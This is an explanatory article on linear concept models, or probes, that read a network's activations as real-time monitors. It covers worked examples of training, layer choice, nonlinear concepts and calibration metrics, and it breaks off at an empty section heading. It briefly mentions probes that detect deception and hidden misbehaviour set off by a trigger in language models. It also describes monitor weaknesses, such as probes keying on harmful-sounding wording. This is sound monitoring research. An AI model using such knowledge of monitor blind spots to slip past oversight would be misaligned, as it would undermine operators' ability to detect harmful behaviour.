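# Calibrated linear concept models as real-time monitors of deep networks

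## What a concept model is and what it monitors

A concept model is a small classifier that takes the intermediate results of a large trained neural network, the main network, and gives a score for one property that people have named, such as "arm" in a street scene or "request for attack code" in a message to a chatbot. It doesn't change the main network's weights or output. Since the main network computes its intermediate results anyway, the concept model needs very little extra computation, and engineers can run it on every camera frame or user request. That makes concept models candidates for runtime monitoring, which means checking a network while it is in use and raising an alarm when something looks wrong. Language model researchers usually call a concept model a probe.

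### Layers and activations

A deep network processes its input in a series of steps called layers. Each layer uses weights learned in training to combine the previous layer's numbers into new ones. An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer produces at one position in the input. The meaning of "position" depends on the kind of network.

ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, takes as input a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) lists the sizes of its layers. About halfway through the network, the output is a feature map, a block of 1,024 channels on a 14 by 14 grid. Each channel records how strongly one learned filter responds at each place in the picture. The grid keeps the picture's layout, so each of its 196 cells lines up with a patch 16 pixels on a side,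 though the values in a cell also depend on pixels around that patch. The 1,024 channel values at one cell are the activation at that cell.

In a language model the positions are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After every layer, the open model Llama-3.1-8B represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers (Tsatsos, 2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*). A request of 20 tokens yields 20 of these activations per layer. Each vector depends on its own token and all the tokens before it, so the last vector can carry information about the whole request.

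### From an activation to a score

A linear classifier turns an activation h into a single number by weighting its entries and adding them up:

z = w · h + b

The vector w holds one weight for each entry of h, and b is a constant offset. The result z is the logit. A logit can take any value, so the sigmoid function then squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose an activation had only three entries, h = (2, 0, 1), with weights w = (1.5, −1, 0.5) and offset b = −2. The logit is 3 + 0 + 0.5 − 2 = 1.5, and the sigmoid of 1.5 is about 0.82. A logit of 0 gives 0.5, and a logit of −1.5 gives 0.18. The formula does not guarantee that an input with a score of 0.82 is 82% likely to be an arm. Agreement between the score and the observed frequency is called calibration, and it has to be checked and often repaired separately.

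Geometrically, the activations with a logit of zero form a flat boundary through the space of activations, and w is perpendicular to it. As Tsatsos notes, an activation can move any distance at right angles to w without changing the score. A linear concept model on Llama therefore responds to only one direction in a 4,096-dimensional space. This keeps the model tiny (4,096 weights and an offset, compared with roughly eight billion weights in the main network), but it can only work where the examples with the concept lie mostly on one side of a flat boundary.

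A concept model is attached to a network by sending a copy of one layer's output to the classifier, while the main network runs as before. In a vision network, the classifier usually applies the same w and b at every cell of the feature map, which is a 1×1 convolution. On the ResNet-50 layer above, this gives a 14 by 14 grid of scores, which can be enlarged to the size of the image to show where the arm is. *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* (Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid, 2022) attaches concept models to object detectors in this way. With text, the classifier scores each token, and a pooling rule combines the scores into one decision. The simplest linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) averages w · h over all tokens, adds b, applies the sigmoid and compares the result with a threshold.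 If the result is above the threshold, the operator can intervene before the model continues answering.

### Measuring detection

Suppose a monitor watches 1,000 requests, 50 of which ask for attack code. It raises an alarm on 40 of those 50 and on 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Its true positive rate, also called recall, is 40/50, or 80%, and its false positive rate is 95/950, or 10%. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 40/135, or about 30%.

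Precision depends heavily on how common the concept is. If only 10 requests in 10,000 asked for attack code, the same monitor, with both rates unchanged, would raise 8 correct alarms and 999 false ones, for a precision below 1%. A false positive rate that seems acceptable in a laboratory test can therefore make a monitor useless on real traffic, where attacks are rare.

All these figures change with the threshold. To compare detectors without choosing one, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. For example, if three positives score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four negatives score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the positive scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.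 The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. A monitor can therefore have an excellent AUROC but output probabilities that are badly wrong.

The choice of test cases matters at least as much as the choice of metric. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words ("kill a Python process" and "kill a person"). On prompt types held out from training, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a text-only classifier. On a second collection of prompts, this advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign requests that sound harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to whether a request sounds harmful. A concept model labelled "harmful request" may therefore detect something other than what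 its trainer intended.

For images there is the further question of where the concept is. A wrist might cover 1% of a picture, and a model that marked no pixels at all would then be right about 99% of them, so plain pixel accuracy says little. Set intersection over union (sIoU) leaves out the pixels that both the model and the annotators left blank. It adds up, over a whole test set, the pixels that both marked, and divides by the pixels that at least one of them marked:

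sIoU = Σ |predicted ∩ true| / Σ |predicted ∪ true|

If the two masks share 80 of the 110 pixels they cover together in one picture, and 2 of 18 in another, the sIoU is (80 + 2)/(110 + 18), or about 0.64.

This measure penalizes small errors more heavily on small objects, as Schwalbe (2021) points out in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*. Shifting a mask of 20 by 20 pixels sideways by one pixel gives an overlap with the original of 380/420, or 0.90, while the same shift gives 12/20, or 0.60, for a mask of 4 by 4 pixels. Coarse feature maps make such errors hard to avoid. On Mask R-CNN, a large object detector, Schwalbe and colleagues report sIoU values from 0.12 for wrists to 0.42 for eyes at a threshold of 0.5. Size alone doesn't explain this range, since eyes are small too. The reference masks are also approximate, because the researchers derived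 them from marked joints and facial points instead of tracing outlines. A value of 0.12 may reflect blurred edges as much as missed wrists, and is not a detection rate of 12%.

### From measuring instrument to monitor

Alain and Bengio introduced the word "probe" for these classifiers in 2016. They wanted to understand networks, not monitor them in use, and compared probes to thermometers measuring temperature at many places at once. They attached a probe after each of the 16 blocks of ResNet-50 and trained each one to predict the same image classes as the network. The probes' error fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last, with one small reversal. Later layers cannot contain more information about the image than earlier ones, but they make that information easier for a linear classifier to use, which is why the choice of layer matters so much for a concept model.

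That experiment used only the main network's own classes. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) let the analyst define a new concept by collecting examples of it, in some cases as few as 30 pictures from a search engine. They trained a linear classifier to separate the activations of these examples from those of random pictures, and called the vector perpendicular to its boundary a concept activation vector. They used this vector to test whether a prediction depends on the concept. If moving the activation slightly in the "striped" direction raises the network's score for "zebra", the prediction is sensitive to stripes. A concept model may reliably detect stripes in a layer even when the network doesn't use them to make its decision, so a high score from the concept model is evidence about what the activation contains but doesn't show how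 the network uses it, if at all.

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, applied the idea to marking concepts pixel by pixel. Earlier work had looked for single filters that respond to single concepts. They instead learned a weighting of all the filters in a layer, and these combinations did better on average, by a factor of up to four for some colours. This result is a good part of the case for using a whole activation vector instead of looking for an "arm neuron".

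In *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, Schwalbe and Schels (2020) applied the method to car safety. They argued that the methods in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, are poor at finding systematic faults in neural networks, and proposed concept analysis as one remedy. They demonstrated it by detecting the digits on speed-limit signs from the activations of a small sign classifier. A single cell was too small to tell some digits apart, because a 3 and a 5 have the same lower half, so they had to give the concept model a window of 3 by 4 cells.

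Schwalbe's doctoral thesis, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (2022), explains that many safety requirements connect everyday concepts, for example that eyes usually belong to an obstacle. An object detector outputs "person" or "car" but not "eyes", so its output alone is not enough to check such a rule. Concept models add outputs for the missing concepts. In the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), Schwalbe therefore emphasizes concepts absent from the main network's final output, and calls for simple concept models so that the check does not bring in a second opaque system. The approach had at first worked poorly for object parts. Net2Vec's average sIoU for them was below 0.05, which Schwalbe found a model could match by marking every pixel. The 2021 study made the approach work for body parts on large detectors. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid then added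 calibration and used the concept models' scores in logical rules about body parts and persons.

Probes for language models went through a similar change, from an analysis tool to a deployment tool, as Khatri (2026) puts it in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*. Researchers have trained probes to detect false statements, deception and hidden misbehaviour that a trigger sets off. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) used probes to detect high-stakes conversations with Llama-3.3-70B. Google DeepMind has gone further, drawing on work by Kramár and colleagues to deploy probes for cyberattack requests in the public versions of Gemini.

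### Monitors that flag only novelty

Another family of monitors also reads activations but needs no named concepts. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) record whether each neuron in a layer near the network's output is on (above zero) or off. After training, they run the training data through the network once more and store the on/off patterns of the correctly classified examples for each class. In use, the monitor raises a warning if the current pattern differs from every pattern stored for the predicted class in more than a set number of neurons.

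One test used a network that reads handwritten digits and misclassifies 1.19% of its validation images. When the monitor required an exact match, it flagged 7.66% of the images, and the network had misclassified 10.7% of those. When the monitor allowed differences in two neurons, it flagged only 0.6% of the images, and the network had misclassified 31.7% of those. Precision roughly tripled, but these figures imply that recall fell from about 69% of the network's errors to about 16%.

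Such an alarm means that the decision has no close precedent in the training data, but it doesn't show why. In the example that Cheng and colleagues use, the network misclassifies a scooter as a car and the monitor raises an alarm, but an ordinary car at a strange angle might set off the same alarm. The method does, however, need no extra labels and can react to things nobody thought to name. A concept model needs labelled examples, and its output shows the operator which concept it has detected. But it will also give a score, possibly a very confident one, to an input unlike anything in its training data.

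For a concept that people can name and label, the more direct alternative to a concept model is a separate classifier that reads the picture or text from scratch. Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking every conversation with a second language model of comparable ability could double the cost of running the service. Whether a concept model is an acceptable substitute depends on how much computing it saves, how much less accurate it is than the separate classifier and the main network, and whether calibration makes its score a probability that an operator can act on. In the first results from vision, Schwalbe and colleagues measured slight gains from calibrating their concept models.

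## Training a linear classifier on a layer's activations

To train a concept model, an engineer collects labelled examples, runs the finished main network on them, stores one layer's activations, and fits the concept model's weights w and offset b to those activations. The main network's own weights stay frozen throughout.

### Collecting examples and storing activations

The training set needs positive examples, which contain the concept, and negative ones, which don't. For text, one label per request is often enough. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, label each prompt 1 or 0 and keep only the activation at its last token.

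Locating a concept in a picture takes more work, because each example needs a mask that marks the concept's pixels. For the 2021 study of body parts, Schwalbe generated masks from the joints and facial points that annotators had already marked in MS COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. A program drew a thick line along each arm and leg and a dot on each hand, foot and eye. This gave more than 10,000 training annotations for each body part, though the outlines were rough.

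Because the main network is frozen, the engineer can compute each example's activations once and reuse them for every training pass. The ResNet-50 layer with 1,024 channels on a 14 by 14 grid produces 200,704 numbers per picture. At two bytes each, that is 0.4 megabytes, so 10,000 pictures fill about 4 gigabytes. Schwalbe also used a two-byte format, but did not store the largest blocks of Mask R-CNN. Net2Vec, the method Schwalbe started from, kept only the highest 0.5% of activation values, and finding the cutoff required loading the whole dataset's activations into memory at once. Schwalbe left this step out, and the test results did not change.

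Before fitting the classifier, the engineer sets some examples aside for testing. All cells from one picture should go together into either the training set or the test set. Neighbouring cells carry nearly the same information, so testing the classifier on neighbours of cells it was trained on would make it look better than it is.

### Fitting the weights

Training searches for the w and b that give high scores to positive examples and low scores to negative ones. The usual loss, the quantity to minimise, is the cross-entropy plus a penalty on large weights:

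L(w, b) = −(1/n) Σ [ yᵢ log σ(zᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(zᵢ)) ] + λ‖w‖²

Here n is the number of examples, yᵢ is 1 if example i is positive and 0 if it is negative, zᵢ is its logit, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. A positive example with a score of 0.82 adds −log 0.82, or about 0.2, to the sum, while a negative example with the same score adds −log 0.18, or about 1.7.

The optimiser lowers the loss in many small steps. For a single example, and leaving the penalty aside, one step is

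w ← w − η(σ(z) − y)h and b ← b − η(σ(z) − y)

where η is the step size. Take the activation h = (2, 0, 1), which scored 0.82 with w = (1.5, −1, 0.5) and b = −2, and suppose that its label is negative. With η = 0.1 the weights become (1.34, −1, 0.42), the offset becomes −2.08, and the score falls to 0.73. The second weight stays where it was because the second entry of the activation is zero.

The regularisation penalty λ‖w‖² stops the weights from growing without limit. Without it, whenever a flat boundary separates the training examples perfectly, doubling w and b always lowers the loss, so training keeps increasing the weights and pushes every training score towards 0 or 1. Perfect separation is common in this setting because a flat boundary can almost always split 400 points in 4,096 dimensions, even with random labels. The engineer chooses λ by comparing several values on held-out examples.

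Alain and Bengio note that fitting a linear classifier by cross-entropy is a convex problem, so the optimiser can't get stuck in a local minimum. Adding the penalty makes the best solution unique, so two engineers with the same data and λ should arrive at the same concept model.

Masks complicate this, because most cells are negative and researchers often use losses that rebalance the two classes. Some of these losses aren't convex, such as Net2Vec's, which uses probabilities in place of their logarithms. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, fitted linear models to single pictures with this loss and counted how often the predicted mask did not overlap the true one at all. On one layer of DETR, an object detector, this happened in 96.6% of the fits when every weight started at one, and in 1.2% when every weight started at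 zero.

These settings were also important for body parts. Schwalbe replaced plain gradient descent with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Schwalbe also raised the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.001, cut the batch size from 64 to 8, and switched to a loss based on mask overlap. Training then converged within five passes through the data.

### One classifier for every image position

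A linear concept model on an activation with d entries has d weights and one offset, for a total of d + 1 parameters. That is 4,097 parameters for Llama-3.1-8B and, if the classifier reads one cell at a time, 1,025 for the ResNet-50 layer above.

Reading one cell at a time is the same operation as a 1×1 convolution. A convolution slides a window of weights across a grid and computes a weighted sum at each stop. When the window covers a single cell, the sum at row r and column c contains only that cell's channels:

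z(r, c) = w₁h₁(r, c) + w₂h₂(r, c) + … + w_d h_d(r, c) + b

The classifier computes the logit w · h + b at every cell, using the same w and b each time. The 196 cells therefore share 1,025 parameters, and one picture with a mask provides 196 training examples, though far fewer independent ones because neighbouring cells are so alike. Applying the same weights at every cell is a convolution, which deep learning software already runs efficiently, so the concept model needs no special code. The same method works for vision transformers, which process a picture as a list of patches. Mikriukov and colleagues put the patches back into grid order and drop any extra token that belongs to no patch.

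The alternative is to feed the whole layer to one classifier, as Kim and colleagues did. This takes 200,705 parameters on the same ResNet-50 layer, and Schwalbe notes in a review that the classifier's output makes it hard to tell where in the picture the concept is. Early layers need even more parameters. Alain and Bengio found that some layers of Inception v3, another image classifier, have a few million values, so a single probe for all the image classes could take up several gigabytes, more than the network itself. They reduced the number of inputs by reading a fixed random subset of the values or by pooling each channel over the grid into one number.

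A window larger than one cell gives the classifier more context but requires more parameters. The 3 by 4 window that Schwalbe and Schels used for digits would need 12,289 parameters on a layer with 1,024 channels. In the 2021 study, Schwalbe tried windows matched to the expected size of each body part on two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG16. These windows improved results somewhat but rarely changed which layer was best, and Schwalbe judged them unnecessary. Using windows of different shapes also makes concepts harder to compare, because their weight vectors have different lengths.

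### Why a flat boundary can be enough

The cells that show an arm are not guaranteed to lie on one side of a flat boundary. The main reason to expect that they roughly will is that the last layer of an image classifier is linear, so training can reduce the network's errors only by rearranging the activations before that layer until flat boundaries separate the classes. Language models end in a similar linear step, from the last activation to a score for every possible next token. Alain and Bengio stress that the training loss directly pressures only the last layer to be linearly separable, so any linear separability in earlier layers is a by-product.

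In ResNet-50, the error of linear probes falls gradually with depth. A linear classifier on the raw pixels gets 99% of the validation images wrong. The error is 77% after the first of the six blocks on the 14 by 14 grid and 51% after the sixth. These six blocks all have 1,024 channels, so the 26-point drop between them can't come from longer activations. Later stages of the network do have more channels, which could help a linear classifier regardless of depth.

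The simplicity of a linear classifier is the basis for the claim that it shows what the network has already computed. It can only weight a layer's activations and add them up, so if it detects arms, the layer must already hold that distinction in a form that is easy to read out. A more powerful classifier may have computed most of the distinction itself. In the extreme case, it could be a complete second vision network, which would succeed even on raw pixels. Schwalbe's review describes the accuracy of a simple concept model as the usual proxy for how well a layer encodes a concept.

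Good probe accuracy doesn't prove that the network *learned* the concept. Alain and Bengio probed a small network for handwritten digits before any training, when its weights were still random. The probes' test error still fell from 8% on the input to 2% on later layers, because even a random layer that sets negative values to zero reshapes the data usefully. The origin of a readable distinction matters less for monitoring, since an operator can use it either way. Whether the network uses the concept in its own decisions is a separate question.

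The reasoning about the last layer also applies only to the classes that the main network was trained to output. Other concepts, such as "arm" in a network that outputs "person" or "stripes" in one that outputs animal names, may have a flat boundary, but this is not guaranteed. The engineer has to test each concept on each candidate layer.

### Choosing a layer

In a 2021 study, Schwalbe ran such a test on AlexNet, VGG16 and Mask R-CNN for legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes. Later layers generally gave the best masks, despite their coarser grids. Schwalbe takes this as a sign that body parts are fairly complex concepts, which a network forms only after many processing steps. Mask R-CNN, the largest of the three networks, performed clearly better than the other two, which did poorly on hands and feet. As with the wrists discussed earlier, rough reference masks and the harsh scoring of small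 objects may partly explain the poor results.

Schwalbe also compared the classifiers' weight vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The vectors for hand and arm were similar, as were those for leg and foot, and the vector for eye differed most from the rest. In the later layers, the vectors for different body parts were less similar, which should make the parts easier to tell apart.

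Deeper layers don't always locate a concept better. Mikriukov and colleagues measured how well a linear model could reproduce the concept mask of a single picture from the activations of different layers. On EfficientNet, an image classifier, the average overlap (intersection over union) was 0.67 in the middle of the tested layers and 0.55 in the last. On the vision transformer ViT, it fell from 0.69 in the second tested layer to 0.55 in the last. They suggest that a network trained to name the main object needs little information about its exact position by the last layers, and in EfficientNet the activation grid also gets coarser. In DETR, the overlap fell from 0.77 to 0.66 at a layer that compresses 2,048 channels into 256. These figures measure fit to the training picture, so they are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of performance on new pictures.

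A driving monitor may need more than one concept model for people if a layer represents nearby and distant people differently. Schwalbe tested this by sorting the people in MS COCO by their estimated size in the picture and comparing three size groups. The results differed between the groups no more than expected from the way small objects are scored. Training a separate concept model for one group brought no clear benefit and sometimes made the results worse, which suggests that the groups share at least part of their representation. In the best layers, the weight vectors for single groups had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the vector for all sizes, and the vector for distant people differed from it most.

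This supports using one concept model per body part, within the range that Schwalbe tested. Size estimates were possible for only about 46% of the annotations. The rest include crowds and very small figures, for which the dataset marks no joints. A monitor in a car would encounter both, and a team that wants to test it on them would have to collect its own images.

In practice, the engineer trains one concept model per candidate layer and keeps the one that performs best on validation examples. The computation is manageable because one run of the main network produces the activations of every layer. The reported accuracy should come from a third set of examples, used neither to train the models nor to choose the layer.

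### Combining layers

A concept model can use activations from every layer instead of just one. Beaglehole and colleagues do this for language models in two stages. They first train a predictor on each layer and extract from it a direction c, a vector of length 1. They then reduce each layer's activation h to the number c · h (or to a few numbers, with several directions per layer) and train a second predictor on the numbers from all the layers.

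If both stages use linear predictors, the combined classifier is also linear, and its input is the activations of all layers joined into one vector. If the second stage gives layer l the weight v, that layer contributes v(c · h) = (vc) · h. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 4,096 entries, so the combined classifier has 131,072 weights. Fitting it in two stages limits the risk of overfitting, because with one direction per layer the second stage learns only 33 parameters.

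The table gives the accuracies that Beaglehole and colleagues report for linear regression on Llama-3.1-8B. The first three benchmarks test for hallucinations, meaning false statements that a language model makes up. In HaluEval-Wild, the classifier instead sorts users' questions into six types that tend to provoke hallucinations.

| Benchmark | Best single layer | All layers combined |
|---|---|---|
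| HaluEval, question answering | 92.0% | 92.9% |
| HaluEval, general | 78.6% | 84.0% |
| FAVA | 62.6% | 66.1% |
| HaluEval-Wild | 68.6% | 63.7% |

The clearest gain, on the general part of HaluEval, came in a transfer test in which the researchers reused directions learned from question answering. On FAVA and HaluEval-Wild, the results varied by 4 to 9 points between random splits of the data, so neither the gain nor the loss there means much. Results on harmful and dishonest content were just as uneven. On AgentHarm, a collection of harmful tasks, combining layers raised Llama-3.3-70B's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) from 0.669 to 0.825. On TruthGen, a test for untruthful answers, the same model's score fell from 0.907 to 0.906.

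A combined classifier also can't produce a score until the last layer has run, whereas a concept model on a middle layer can raise an alarm halfway through the forward pass.

### Concepts that one direction misses

Some concepts can't be detected by any linear classifier, because of how the activations are arranged. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a network that tells tigers, lions, cows and zebras apart, with "stripes" as the concept. Suppose that its activations had only two entries and put the animals at the corners of a square: lions at (0, 0), tigers at (0, 1), zebras at (1, 0) and cows at (1, 1). A straight line can cut off any one corner, so each class is linearly separable from the others, but no straight line separates the striped animals from the other two. For a classifier with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b, positive logits for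 tigers and zebras require w₂ + b > 0 and w₁ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Negative logits for lions and cows require b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, a contradiction. Logicians call this pattern exclusive-or, because the concept is present when exactly one of the two entries is 1.

The problem is rarer with real activations because they have many more entries, and a flat boundary could split the four points in any way if they didn't lie in one plane. The problem is therefore most likely in narrow layers near the output, where training has arranged the activations around the network's own classes and a concept like stripes cuts across those classes.

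Crabbé and van der Schaar's remedy is to give up the flat boundary. Their concept activation region is the part of activation space where positive examples are denser than negative ones. The starting point is a density score:

ρ(h) = average of κ(h, p) over the positive examples p − average of κ(h, q) over the negative examples q

The kernel κ is large when two activations are close together and small when they are far apart. An activation near a cluster of zebra activations gets a positive score even if the tiger activations lie elsewhere. Comparing each new activation with every stored example is slow, so the final classifier is a support vector machine, which keeps only the examples that determine the boundary.

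They tested this on networks for handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and bird species, with 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept. The curved boundary was substantially more accurate than the linear one on new examples, especially in the last layers, where the linear classifier lost accuracy. They also shuffled the labels to check whether a classifier could have done as well by chance. All the concept classifiers passed this test except some on the two earliest layers tested in the bird network.

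A second result in the same paper provides little evidence about linear detection. Across classes, the share of examples inside the concept region was compared with the true share that had the concept, and the correlation was 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds. The linear method's scores had correlations of only 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52. But those scores come from Kim and colleagues' test, which measures how sensitive a prediction is to a concept, not how many examples have the concept.

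The gain in accuracy requires more computation and memory at runtime. A linear model does one multiplication per entry of the activation, while a kernel classifier that kept 100 examples would do roughly 100 times as much work and would have to store those examples. The kernel classifier also has no single vector to compare with those of other concepts. Curved boundaries aren't always needed. Crabbé and van der Schaar used a linear kernel to look for five grades of prostate cancer in a network that predicts patients' deaths, and accuracy on new patients was between 90% and 100%.

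Mikriukov and colleagues studied how a concept's examples are spread out. They fitted a separate linear model to each picture, called its weight vector a local concept embedding, and grouped similar vectors into clusters. In the two object detectors they tested, the vectors for "car" fell into three clusters, for near, middle-distance and far cars. "Truck" covered vans, pickups and semi-trailers, and some of its vectors overlapped with those for "car" and "bus". A single linear model trained on all pictures averages over such groups, and the smaller ones can disappear.

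The results for "car" at the three distances are compatible with Schwalbe's finding that one model works for body parts of all sizes, although they appear to contradict it. A cosine similarity of 0.7 allows for differences between size groups, and a vector fitted to one picture also depends on that picture's background, which changes with distance.

Splitting a concept into clusters and using one averaged vector per cluster gave masks about as good as those from Net2Vec's single vector, or slightly better. This comparison favors the clusters, because it used the best-matching cluster for each picture, and a monitor would have to choose one without seeing the true mask. One vector averaged over all pictures did worse than Net2Vec. Fitting the local vectors takes about as long as fitting one global model, but the time and memory for clustering grow with the square of the number of pictures.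 For "car", the researchers also had to set the cutoff between clusters by hand. The method is therefore more useful for finding out why a concept model misses some cases than for replacing it.

Once the engineer knows the groups, they can fix this by training one linear model for each and taking the highest logit. In the animal example, the tiger model can have the logit −h₁ + h₂ − 0.5 and the zebra model h₁ − h₂ − 0.5. The higher of the two is 0.5 for tigers and zebras and −0.5 for lions and cows, so together the models classify all four animals correctly. Using two models doubles the number of parameters to 2(d + 1), which is still far fewer than a kernel classifier stores.

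### How many labels a concept needs

Published studies have used from dozens to thousands of labels per concept. Kim and colleagues defined some concepts with as few as 30 pictures, Crabbé and van der Schaar used 400 to 500 examples per concept, and Schwalbe had more than 10,000 annotations for each body part. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because a label for a whole picture gives one training example, while a mask gives one for every cell of the activation map. Concepts that vary more in appearance also need more examples.

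Linear models work well when labelled examples are few because they have little freedom to fit accidents of the training set. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding a hidden layer of 100 units would raise the classifier's parameter count from 4,097 to 409,801. With 200 labelled requests, even the linear model has about twenty times more parameters than examples, so it needs the penalty on large weights. Mikriukov and colleagues could fit their local models to single pictures, and they attribute the lack of overfitting to the rigidity of linear models.

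Having few labels doesn't rule out nonlinear methods. Beaglehole and colleagues report using a kernel method with as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. But for a first concept model trained on a few hundred examples, a regularised linear classifier is the safer choice.

The same rigidity is also a weakness when the concept has rare varieties. Mikriukov and colleagues warn that a linear model can average out the smaller groups with as few as 50 to 100 training examples. If 10 of 100 labelled cars are distant, the other 90 largely determine the direction of w, and collecting more cars in the same proportions won't change that. The engineer would do better to label additional distant cars and measure accuracy on them separately.

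## Turning scores into calibrated probabilities

A concept model is calibrated if about 80% of the cases it scores 0.8 contain the concept, and likewise for every other score. Engineers check this on labelled examples not used in training, and usually have to correct the scores afterwards.

### Measuring the gap between score and frequency

A single case can't show whether a score of 0.8 was right, because the concept is either present or absent. The expected calibration error (ECE) therefore sorts the test cases into bins by score, often ten bins of width 0.1. In each bin it compares the average score with the share of positive cases, and it weights the gap by the share of all n cases that fall in the bin:

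ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) · |share of positives in Bₘ − average score in Bₘ|

The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest single gap.

Suppose a concept model for attack code scores 1,000 requests. It gives 100 of them a score of 0.9, and 60 of these ask for attack code. It gives the other 900 a score of 0.1, and 45 of these ask for attack code. The gaps are |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30 and |0.05 − 0.10| = 0.05, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.075, and the maximum calibration error (MCE) is 0.30. Even with this seemingly tolerable ECE, an operator who treated the 0.9 score as a probability would expect 90 of the top 100 requests to ask for attack code, when only 60 do.

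The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the score p and the label y:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score in the example is 0.078. If the model had scored the two groups 0.60 and 0.05 instead, the ECE would be zero and the Brier score 0.067. The Brier score usually stays above zero even with perfect calibration, as Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) note in *Know What You Don't Know*. Measures based on bins, however, can give a good result for a model that scores every case the same. A model that scored all 1,000 requests 0.105, the overall share of attacks, would have an ECE of zero but be useless as a monitor. Its Brier score would be 0.094, the worst of the three.

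When all the cases in a bin have the same score, the Brier score splits exactly into two parts:

Brier = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) · (score − share of positives)² + Σ (|Bₘ| / n) · share of positives · (1 − share of positives)

The first part measures miscalibration and is 0.011 in the example. The second part, 0.067, is small only if the model puts positives and negatives into different bins. Correcting the scores removes the first part but cannot reduce the second.

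The ECE can also hide large calibration errors when a concept is rare. If 20 of 10,000 requests score 0.9 but only 2 of those 20 are attacks, the gap in that bin is 0.8. This adds only 0.0016 to the ECE because nearly all requests are in the lowest bin. The MCE would show the gap, but it is noisy with only 20 cases in the bin. Bins above the alarm threshold are therefore worth checking separately.

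The ECE also changes with the width of the bins, so *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) relies mainly on the Kuiper statistic. This statistic sorts the cases by score, keeps a running total of label minus score, and takes the distance between the total's highest and lowest points. The paper's version multiplies each difference by the score, so errors among high scores count for more.

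### What a monitor gains from calibration

Calibration gives a threshold a fixed meaning. If the scores are calibrated and the alarm sounds at 0.6, a request that just reaches the threshold has a 60% chance of being an attack, and the average score of the flagged requests is the expected precision. An operator can then choose the threshold by weighing the harm of false alarms against the harm of missed attacks. Without calibration, the same score means different things for different kinds of input. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes that tell correct medical statements from incorrect ones. For one language model, the cutoff with the best balance of true and false positives ranged from 0.04 to 1.00, depending on the register of the statements.

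Calibration also makes the outputs of several concept models comparable. A score of 0.7 should be equally strong evidence for "eye" and for "arm", but it isn't if one model is overconfident. Schwalbe and colleagues needed comparable scores because their logical rules treat each score as a degree of truth. They point out that such rules assume a higher value always means "more true", and a badly calibrated model can break that assumption.

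*Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) deals with the same problem in routing questions among several language models. A probe on each model predicts whether that model will answer a question correctly, and a router uses the predictions to choose a model. Recalibrating each probe separately doesn't change how it ranks questions, but it does change how scores compare across models, so the router may make different choices.

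Some uses of a score depend only on how it ranks the options. Park and colleagues study process reward models, which score the steps of a language model's reasoning, and note that picking the best of several attempts doesn't require calibrated scores, but deciding how many attempts to make does. To be 95% sure of at least one correct answer takes 5 independent attempts if each succeeds with probability 0.5, and 14 if the true probability is 0.2. Similarly, a monitor needs calibrated scores when it is used to decide how much human attention a request deserves, but not when it is used only to decide which of two requests is worse.

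### Why rescaling leaves the AUROC unchanged

Applying a strictly increasing function g to the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged. If a positive case has score s⁺ and a negative case has score s⁻, then g(s⁺) > g(s⁻) exactly when s⁺ > s⁻, and g(s⁺) = g(s⁻) exactly when s⁺ = s⁻. The AUROC depends only on these comparisons.

The same argument applies to the whole trade-off between true and false positives, because for every threshold t on the old scores, the threshold g(t) on the new scores flags the same cases. Calibration of this kind can't turn a weak detector into a good one, but it lets the operator see how weak the detector is.

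The proof holds only if the same function is applied to every case. If an engineer fits a separate function for each language or camera type, cases from different groups can change order, which can raise or lower the overall AUROC.

### Correcting for how rare the concept is

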